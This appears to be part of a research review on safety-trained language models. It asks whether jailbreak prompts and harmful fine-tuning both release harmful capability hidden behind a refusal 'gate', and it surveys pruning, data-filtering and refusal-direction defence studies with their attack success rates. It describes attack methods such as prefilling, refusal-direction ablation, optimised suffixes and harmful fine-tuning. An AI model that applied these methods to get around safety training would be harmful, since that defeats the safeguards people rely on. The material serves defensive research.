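The gate hypothesis grew out of research on fine-tuning in general. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a *wrapper*, that made the capabilities appear to have changed. A hidden capability returned within a few gradient steps of further fine-tuning on a task that needed it. They also warned that someone could remove a safety wrapper by accident while training a model for an unrelated purpose. Their tasks followed explicit rules, which makes the internal changes easier to trace but leaves open how far the result applies to chat models.

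Two months later, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about toxic text. They trained GPT2-medium, a small model even then, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model avoided toxic output by bypassing capabilities from pretraining that were still there. A simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back.

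Researchers have since disputed how the bypass works. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that dampening a few "toxic neurons" explains only part of the drop in toxicity. This is evidence against a mechanism confined to those neurons, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the capability survives.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

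These early studies looked at what training adds. Orgad and colleagues instead removed weights from trained models to find which ones harmful answers depend on. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

They first disabled refusal in each model and collected its own answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each weight W, they then computed a score

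s = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer | request),

and averaged it over the examples. Setting W to zero changes the weight by −W, so the loss L changes by approximately −s. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, then s is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less likely, so this weight helps to produce it. A weight with a positive score makes the harmful answer less likely, and the researchers left those alone.

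Many weights that contribute to harmful answers presumably contribute to other answers too. To avoid removing these, Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign of the score, because a large effect in either direction marks a weight as important. They set to zero only the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

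This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but less than removing the top-ranked ones did, especially under stronger attacks.

#### Eight ways of attacking the pruned models

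A pruned model might give fewer harmful answers simply because it refuses more. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested it with eight classes of attack, mostly on requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. The main three were prefilling, pruning the weights behind refusal, and harmful fine-tuning. The other five gave these average scores before and after pruning:

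| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Encoded requests | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 example dialogues | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

A dash means the attack had already failed on the original model. For instance, Llama could not decode the requests, and the suffix led the Qwen models to answer about unrelated topics.

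Most of these attacks were fairly weak even before pruning, so combining the first two gives a harder test. With the refusal weights removed and the answer prefilled, Llama scored 0.67 without the harmful-answer pruning and 0.35 with it. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The result looks less complete than it does in the paper's summary, since two of the three models kept a good part of their ability to give harmful answers. Pruning could achieve reductions of more than 90% on the AdvBench requests set aside for choosing its settings, so the method probably works best on requests like the ones it started from.

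With four example dialogues in the context, the pruned Llama model scored 0.004, but with 16 it scored 0.245, slightly above the original. Demonstrations in the prompt may restore some of the lost ability without changing any weights. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the damaged model may instead be repeating harmful material from the dialogues without adding anything new.

#### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

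The researchers chose which weights to prune using one kind of harm, then tested the pruned model on a different kind. They removed any request that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights behind malware answers also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and pruning for the other categories reduced other harms in much the same way. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

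The same method could not isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that mattered most for trivia, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. So the method does not always find weights that can be removed without affecting other behaviour.

These findings make broad transfer a poor way to choose between the two hypotheses. Fine-tuning on one kind of harm could cause other kinds of harmful answers because it disables a shared refusal mechanism, or because it strengthens weights the model uses to produce all of them.

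### What the pruned models can still do

If the pruned weights stored an understanding of harm, removing them should also stop a model from recognising harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues asked the models to refuse such requests, to say whether they were harmful, and to explain why:

| | Llama, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score with prefilling | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
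| Refuses plain harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Calls a harmful request harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Calls a harmless request harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanation, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models could still recognise and explain harm, although not quite as well as before. Llama in particular became much too ready to call harmless requests harmful. The researchers had to prefill the answers to get these results, because pruning made the models refuse almost every request for an explanation. They interpret refusal as a gate that can block access to all kinds of abilities, including harmless ones.

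The pruned Llama also refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3% before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but began with an apology in 73.0% of cases. General test scores mostly held up, with the largest drops in instruction following.

This over-caution could mean that some of the pruned weights suppress refusal instead of helping to write harmful text. The tests with refusal disabled are meant to rule this out, and in them the pruned models often produced repetitive or meaningless text. But one published example is a loop of garbled warnings against giving the information, which looks more like a broken refusal than a failed attempt to help. Disabling refusal by pruning may leave enough of it to interfere with the answer.

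The two sets of weights do at least have different layouts. In all three models, removing the refusal weights from only five to seven neighbouring layers stopped refusal as thoroughly as removing them everywhere. Nothing comparable worked for harmful answers. Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models even half the network was not enough. This fits the picture of a narrow gate in front of broader machinery. (Harmful fine-tuning can still break refusal outside its usual layers, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found when it froze them.)

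Pruning refusal more aggressively also impaired the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's explanations of why requests were harmful. They were still fluent, but many made no sense. For example, the model objected to a request about pirating software on the grounds that "pirate software" was ambiguous.

### How safety training changes the machinery

In its simplest form, the gate hypothesis says that safety training leaves the machinery behind the gate as pretraining made it. Orgad and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. At each stage, they measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points:

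| Last stage of training | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

A larger reduction for the same loss of other abilities means that harmful answers depend more on weights of their own, which the researchers call *separability*. Under prefilling, separability rises throughout training. The last column shows two parts to this rise. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mostly by strengthening refusal, so much of its effect disappears once refusal is gone. From DPO onwards, pruning also impairs the harmful answers themselves.

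The 10-point allowance is large for models that answered only 33% to 45% of the trivia questions. With a limit of 5 points and refusal disabled, the reduction was 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after reinforcement learning, so the larger allowance does not explain the jump at DPO.

Other models fit the same pattern. Under prefilling and the 5-point limit, pruning reduced harmful answers by 47.5% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in the chat version. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed little separability once refusal was disabled. The base versions of Qwen2.5 were already highly separable, but they also refused many requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal. Separability also grew with size, from none in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters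 to the most at 14 and 32 billion.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to answer harmfully into a smaller and more distinct set of weights. They acknowledge that comparing OLMo checkpoints isn't a controlled experiment. Each checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before, so DPO is only one of several possible causes of the final jump.

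If they are right, safety training changes the model's underlying machinery as well as adding a gate, so the simple gate hypothesis is wrong about safety training. It could still be right about the attacks. Prefilling and disabling refusal both get harmful answers from models that have been through all of these stages, without teaching them anything about harmful tasks, so the capability is still available even though it has moved within the network.

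### Fine-tuning a pruned model

Pruned models are good for testing whether fine-tuning builds harmful capability, because some of the machinery is missing. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 hand-checked harmful examples. The models began to give harmful answers again, and much of the ability seemed to have returned, according to the automatic score.

The recovery seemed smaller when the researchers examined the answers more closely. They prefilled each answer and asked a second judge to rate, from 1 to 10, how much the model's continuation would help someone with bad intentions. The original models had a median score of 9 after the same fine-tuning. The pruned models scored lower, with many more answers between 1 and 4. Some of these had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content. Others stopped before reaching the substance or changed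 the subject.

When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, the fine-tuned original model wrote a specification, which StrongREJECT scored 0.95. The pruned model only named the tool and described it in one sentence, but its answer still scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model wrote a condemnation, which scored 0.47, higher than the 0.36 for the original model's praise. An attack success rate based on such scores would badly overstate what fine-tuning had restored.

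Thirty examples are far too few to contain the information needed to answer the test requests, so where a fine-tuned model gave substantive answers, most of that information must have survived pruning. Fine-tuning rebuilt the model's ability to express it. This is evidence that fine-tuning can do more than remove refusal, at least when the model has been damaged.

It is much weaker evidence about ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which starts from an intact model. There, the same 30 examples might not rebuild anything. The incomplete recovery is also hard to interpret, because pruning may have destroyed some knowledge, or 30 examples may be too few to restore access to it. Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples would help, provided the extra examples did not contain the answers to the test requests.

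Fine-tuning on harmless data is a useful comparison because it weakens refusal without showing the model any harmful answers. In the table of attacks, it raised the pruned Llama's score only to 0.036, so weakening refusal had little effect once pruning had damaged the model's ability to produce harmful answers. The pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.153, about two thirds of the unpruned model's score under the same attack. Either pruning had left more of that ability intact in Qwen, or the fine-tuning had restored some of it.

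Orgad and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Removing the harmful-answer weights before fine-tuning didn't reliably prevent this. Removing a different set, identified from models trained on the bad advice, greatly reduced it, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model harmful through weights other than those it uses to comply with harmful requests.

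### Models that never learned the facts

If both attacks release a stored capability, they should fail on a model that lacks it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, created such models by filtering the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

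Their filter flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list. The stronger version removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the data. The weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it used a classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest option gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second version of the test, which never showed the model the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities about matched the unfiltered model's.

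The attack was further training on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which earlier attacks had usually undone within a few hundred steps. Qi and colleagues needed six steps to remove refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The filtering experiment measured knowledge and the Llama experiment measured compliance, which is the distinction at issue in the gate hypothesis. Teaching a model facts it has never seen takes far more training than changing whether it answers.

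Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a clearer test of whether knowledge is hidden or missing. O'Brien and colleagues also applied *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text, and then fine-tuned the protected models on general text with no particular connection to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the biology knowledge came back. The general text could hardly have taught it, so the models must already have had it. The filtered models gained no biology knowledge from the same training.

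The filtered models still did well on questions when the context included a passage containing the answer. They lacked particular facts, but they could read about a dangerous subject and answer questions on it. Adding circuit breaking made them fail these questions even with the passage, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

The models in this study are base models without instruction training, so they have no refusal behavior to remove. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through a real task. O'Brien and colleagues add that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning takes little compute. They expect getting good training documents to be the greater obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

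Filtering works less well for other kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge but not propensities, such as writing insults or trying to comply with any request. To explain a laboratory method, a model needs precise facts that come from relatively few documents, whereas it can put together an insult from ordinary language.

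This suggests that whether the harmful capability is already there depends on the task. It is already there for hateful text and for subjects that pretraining covered well, and a few examples are enough to elicit it. If the task requires technical information that the model never learned, the fine-tuning data has to supply it.

### Which attack gets better answers?

If prompts and fine-tuning release the same capability, they should get equally good answers unless the attack itself makes the answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss as a "jailbreak tax", the share of accuracy lost on questions that the attacked model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school mathematics problems, so the 91% tax from repeated rewriting means that it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. (The paper's abstract gives the largest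 loss as 92%.) Fine-tuning largely avoided the tax, but its ordinary, correct training examples may have preserved the model's skills while removing its refusals. Examples of harmful answers would not help preserve its mathematical ability. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, harmful fine-tuning of all the weights nearly destroyed Llama-3.1-8B's ability to do mathematics.

Jailbreak prompts also reduced accuracy when the refusals came from a developer's own safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Attacks that rewrote the prompts got answers to more than 99% of these problems, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to mention things like unicorns, so the strange wording alone doesn't explain the loss.

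#### Do more capable models pay less?

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by similar amounts in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and concluded that more capable models don't lose less. A larger study a year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), found the opposite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreak prompts on five of the company's Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

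On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest automatically optimised attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of attack. In the earlier study, the heaviest losses came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt, and rewriting may remove information that even a more capable model cannot recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, and 19 of their 28 attacks encoded the question. A more capable model can recover the original question and answer it. In transcripts from three of the models, decoding success had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

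Zhu and colleagues' results fit the gate hypothesis fairly well. The weights are the same with and without the jailbreak prompt, so the loss of accuracy must come from the extra work the prompt imposes. Accuracy fell more with longer attacks and on questions that require more reasoning. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on a set of difficult science questions and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

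None of this shows that fine-tuning improves the model's existing harmful capability. Showing that would require a fine-tuned model that outperforms a version of the same model that never learned to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions so that they can measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks directly.

In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a task with many steps to a variant of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. A selection of the jailbreak prompts lowered its performance by 40% on average, although it had no refusals to overcome. Jailbreak prompts may still reduce performance most on long tasks, and fine-tuning may have its largest advantage there if it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

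## Does a defence against one attack also stop the other?

If jailbreak prompts and harmful fine-tuning exploit the same weakness, a defence that removes it should make both harder. If a defence stops only one, the two attacks probably work in at least partly different ways.

A defence can also fail against fine-tuning even if it repaired exactly the right thing, because the attacker can train the defence away, whereas a jailbreak prompt has to work on the defended model as it is. Measuring how much extra training the attack needs is therefore more informative than measuring whether it eventually succeeds. A defence's success can be misleading too, because a model that refuses nearly everything will resist both attacks for a while, whatever weaknesses they exploit.

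The cross-tests described so far gave mixed results. Qi and colleagues' recovery training and the HARC method helped much more against jailbreak prompts than against harmful fine-tuning. Du and colleagues' method, which constrains the refusal direction during fine-tuning, also preserved some resistance to jailbreak prompts.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Several newer defences are based on the assumption that jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction. Searching for real jailbreak prompts to train on is slow, so these defences remove the direction from the model's activations during training and teach the model to refuse anyway.

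Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) call their version ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They trained low-rank adapters for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and about as many harmless ones paired with helpful answers. During training, they removed the refusal direction at every layer for a random share of the harmful requests. They recomputed the direction every four steps because training changes it. The finished model runs without this removal.

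In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DeepRefusal. This method keeps one refusal direction fixed throughout training. They picked each layer with probability 0.5, then each token position in the chosen layers with probability 0.5, and removed the refusal direction from the activations there. Each activation therefore lost its refusal component about a quarter of the time, and the model had to rebuild the refusal from what remained. They also began some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, much as Qi and colleagues had done.

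Training against the loss of one direction might just move refusal to another direction that is equally easy to suppress. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore repeat the process. (In engineering, a system *fails closed* if a partial fault makes it deny access instead of granting it.) In each round, they search by gradient descent for a direction whose removal stops refusal and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse with every listed direction removed:

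h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the listed directions. When the list has only one direction, the method is ordinary directional ablation. The experiment ran for ten rounds on each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

All three methods were tried on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the ASR before and after each defence:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
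|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 27.1% → 13.3% | 24.0% → 2.0% | 17.5% → 1.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 29.9% → 11.5% | – | 18.5% → 1.5% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 7.0% → 0.0% | 3.1% → 0.0% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% → 10.4% | 92.5% → 0.2% | 92.0% → 0.0% |

The studies used different requests and judges, so the columns can't be used to rank the methods. In the ReFAT experiment, ordinary training on the same refusals achieved almost nothing against suffixes and rewriting, leaving the figures at 28.3% and 29.1%. The improvement must therefore have come from removing the direction during training.

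Fail-closed training was tested most widely. It cut the average attack success rate across five models and six classes of prompt from 28.4% to 1.6%. Coalson and Hong also optimised three of the attacks directly against each defended model, which is a stricter test than reusing prompts made for the original model.

Each method still fails against some attacks. DeepRefusal lowered the attack success rate for requests rewritten as code from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral-7B. After fail-closed training, requests with scrambled wording still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B. Some of the suffixes that defeated ReFAT made the model switch to Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues had computed ReFAT's refusal direction mostly from standard English, so the training may not have covered refusal in other kinds of language.

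### Is suppression what makes the prompts work?

Earlier evidence that jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction was mostly correlational. Yu and colleagues ran something close to a causal test. They left successful jailbreak prompts from four classes in place and reset the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for every class on all three models.

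Resetting the component to its usual level is better evidence than adding a large extra amount of it, which can make a model refuse almost anything. If the prompt had left the component at its usual level, the reset should have changed little. Coalson and Hong report a similar result. In a version of Gemma2-9B that complied with 82% of scrambled requests, scrambling reduced the activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction lowered the attack success rate to zero, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

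Suppression is therefore one reason many of these prompts succeed. Swain and Dutta rarely got refusals back by restoring a single feature, perhaps because the direction combines the output of many features.

It isn't the only weakness that attacks on the input exploit, though. Xie and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B with only one half of their method, which gives a small cross-test of its own:

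| Refusal training included | Direction ablated | Answer prefilled | Optimised suffix | Request recast as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 83.5% | 82.7% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| Harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Ablation | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Training with harmful openings protected the model against prefilling but hardly at all against ablation. Training with ablation did the reverse. The loss of the refusal signal and the inability to recover from a harmful opening therefore look like separate weaknesses, and removing one leaves the other almost untouched. The suffix attack seems to be able to use either of them, because it still worked half the time until training covered both. (Xie and colleagues tested suffixes on no more than 100 requests, so those figures are rough.)

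A defence against one attack can therefore fail to stop another, even when neither attack changes the weights. Fail-closed training, which uses no harmful openings, fits this pattern in Llama-3-8B, where prefilling still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. But in both Gemma2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time after the same training. The two weaknesses may therefore be more closely linked in some models.

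The protected models also refused more harmless requests, so some of their resistance may simply be greater caution. Adding ablation to the training with harmful openings raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on these requests from 20.0% to 28.5%, and ablating the direction everywhere raised it to 49.5%.

### Does refusal need several directions?

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal fails because suppressing one direction is enough to stop it. Their training created backups for that direction. When they ablated all ten listed directions in the defended Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. In a control, they removed only the newest direction during each round of training, and ablating the ten directions then raised the rate to 97%.

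Among the jailbreak prompts, suffixes weakened each of the first five directions by only 10% to 15%, while rewriting and the genetic algorithm weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Each attack therefore weakened all five directions, but none weakened all five strongly. This is more accurate than Coalson and Hong's conclusion that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. The remaining five directions were inactive on every kind of prompt, and the model may by then have been using forms of refusal that a single direction cannot describe.

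Suppose a model has five directions, and any one of them can cause refusal if it keeps at least 60% of its normal strength. If a prompt cuts two of them by 55% and the other three by 35%, those three stay at 65%, so the model still refuses. A model with only the first two directions would comply, because both would be at 45%.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) casts some doubt on whether such backups are necessary. LAT searches for disturbances of the activations, in any direction, that make a model behave badly, then trains the model to behave well despite them. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, LAT brought the average ASR for prompts down to 2.1%, and its difference from the 1.6% for fail-closed training could be due to chance. But ablating one direction made the LAT versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma2-2B give harmful answers to 51.5% and 56.5% of requests. Two other studies of LAT versions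 of Llama-3-8B found the same pattern. In Yu and colleagues' study, suffixes succeeded 9.1% of the time and removing the refusal direction succeeded 45.0% of the time. In Xie and colleagues' study, the rates were 2.0% and 91.0%.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in Llama-2-7B, though they had expected it to spread refusal out. Two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with 54% in the original chat model. After ablation of its own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, and the original refused 20.4%. They describe LAT as notably worse here, but with 520 requests a gap that small could easily be chance. They tested only ablation, not prompts or fine-tuning.

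A model can therefore resist most jailbreak prompts even if its refusals still depend heavily on one direction. Resistance seems to depend as much on how far a prompt can push the activations as on how many directions support refusal. This weakens the case that redundancy explains why models resist prompts, though redundancy clearly helps against someone who can ablate directions.

### From prompts to changes in the weights

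A model that resists directional ablation also resists abliteration, an attack on the weights, because the two are equivalent. The near-zero ablation figures for DeepRefusal and fail-closed training therefore apply to abliteration too. (ReFAT's test differed slightly, replacing the refusal component with its average for harmless requests instead of zero.) The protection is incomplete, since DeepRefusal left the ASR for ablation at 36.9% in Llama-2-7B, and an attack using a newly optimised direction still got harmful answers to 17.0% of requests from the fail-closed Llama-3-8B.

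Coalson and Hong tested another weight edit, which zeroes the parts of the network that matter for refusal but not for ordinary answers. In three of four original models, this edit raised the ASR to at least 85% and lowered general accuracy by less than 8%. The fail-closed versions lost about 19% of their accuracy before the ASR passed 85%. They measured success by checking for refusal phrases, so some apparent successes in the damaged models may be nonsense.

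Training against the loss of refusal directions can therefore protect a model from both jailbreak prompts and direct edits to the weights. The main experiments on ReFAT and fail-closed training do not include harmful fine-tuning, however, and Xie and colleagues explicitly place it outside the scope of DeepRefusal.

A model's resistance to ablation may not reliably predict its resistance to fine-tuning. Ablation removes only directions that someone chose beforehand, whereas fine-tuning changes whatever still makes harmful answers unlikely. In the example with five directions, training keeps weakening them because the loss stays high until all five are too weak to cause refusal. The layer-freezing experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which the damage moved elsewhere, also supports this.

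Backups might still slow down harmful fine-tuning. One could test this by fine-tuning the original and defended models on the same harmful examples and comparing how many it takes before each stops refusing. If the defended model took many more, that would suggest the prompt defence had also repaired something that fine-tuning exploits.

### A defence built for fine-tuning

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, worked from the other side. Their method, RepNoise, changes a model before its release so that attackers who get the weights will find harmful training difficult. It tries to remove the information from which the model could relearn harmful answers:

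total loss = loss on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful activations from random noise) − β × loss on harmful answers

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The second pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, and the third makes harmful answers less likely. The constants α and β set the strength of the last two terms, which the researchers applied at every layer.

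They tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the defended model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs. A classifier scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness:

| Model before the attack | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
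| Extra refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Same loss without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Extra training on refusals gave no protection. Both the noise term and changes to the early layers were essential against the stronger attacks. Freezing the first layers while applying the defence raised the harmfulness score after an attack back to 0.73. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original.

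These conditions favoured the defender, who in the main tests had trained on the same harmful examples that the attacker used. RepNoise also worked against categories of harm left out of its training if they came from the same dataset, but it could fail on harmful questions from another one. A higher learning rate with 10,000 examples raised the score to 0.74. The outcome also depended on the random seed. At the same learning rate, the defence held for three passes through the examples with one seed but failed after one pass with another. O'Brien and colleagues noted that other safeguards added after pretraining have proved similarly fragile.

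Rosati and colleagues also tested the model's safety when no attacker had changed its weights. They found that RepNoise neither improved nor worsened safety across tests that included adversarial prompts, and they recommend it as a supplement to other defences.

RepNoise's protection fairly clearly doesn't carry over to jailbreak prompts, which is surprising. If RepNoise had removed the parts of the model that produce harmful answers, jailbreak prompts should have got worse answers too, as they did after Orgad and colleagues pruned those parts. RepNoise may instead make harmful behaviour harder to produce through training without making it much harder to elicit from the released model. Llama-2-7B-Chat also resists many jailbreak prompts already, so there may have been little room for improvement.

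### Can a prompt act like a weight update?

Direct comparisons of the attacks give mixed evidence on whether they exploit the same weakness. In a 2024 comparison, adversarial suffixes reduced the expression of the refusal feature, while an attack on the model's weights left it expressed. But when researchers combined the two attacks, they found that stronger jailbreak prompts also make fine-tuning attacks stronger, which suggests some shared weakness.

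There is also a mathematical connection. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding text to a transformer's context has the same effect as leaving the text out and changing the weights. Let a be the attention output at some token without the added text, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. The equivalent change is

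ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a), which equals Wa′, exactly what the MLP would have received with the text present. ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, lower than the rank of most low-rank adapters. This formula is for a simplified block. In a real transformer, where each part adds its output to the residual stream, the equivalent change also includes an added vector, similar to the vectors researchers use for steering.

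In principle, the added text could be the story or suffix that a jailbreak prompt adds to a harmful request. The prompt would then be equivalent to a small weight change, so it might resemble harmful fine-tuning.

The trouble is that ΔW depends on a, which differs from token to token. For an invented example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose the added text changes a from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The formula gives

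ΔW = [0 0; 2 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) as required, but it does nothing to a token whose attention output is (0, 1). If the added text changes that output to (2, 1), the token needs a different update, [0 2; 0 0]. Here a single stored matrix, the sum of the two, could handle both tokens. A real model processes far more distinct activations than any one matrix can match exactly.

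Fine-tuning has to store one update that works for every token in every later conversation. The update equivalent to a prompt differs at each token and is never stored, so it disappears with the prompt. Dherin and colleagues approximated a context with one fixed update, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries. However, they used a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, a much simpler setting than refusal in a chat model.

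The theorem also covers any added text, including a recipe or a polite greeting, so it can't show that jailbreak prompts are especially similar to harmful fine-tuning. It also suggests why a defence like RepNoise might fail to stop jailbreak prompts. RepNoise is meant to make harmful weights hard to reach by gradient descent, but a prompt produces the equivalent of a weight change in a single forward pass, with no training for the defence to obstruct.
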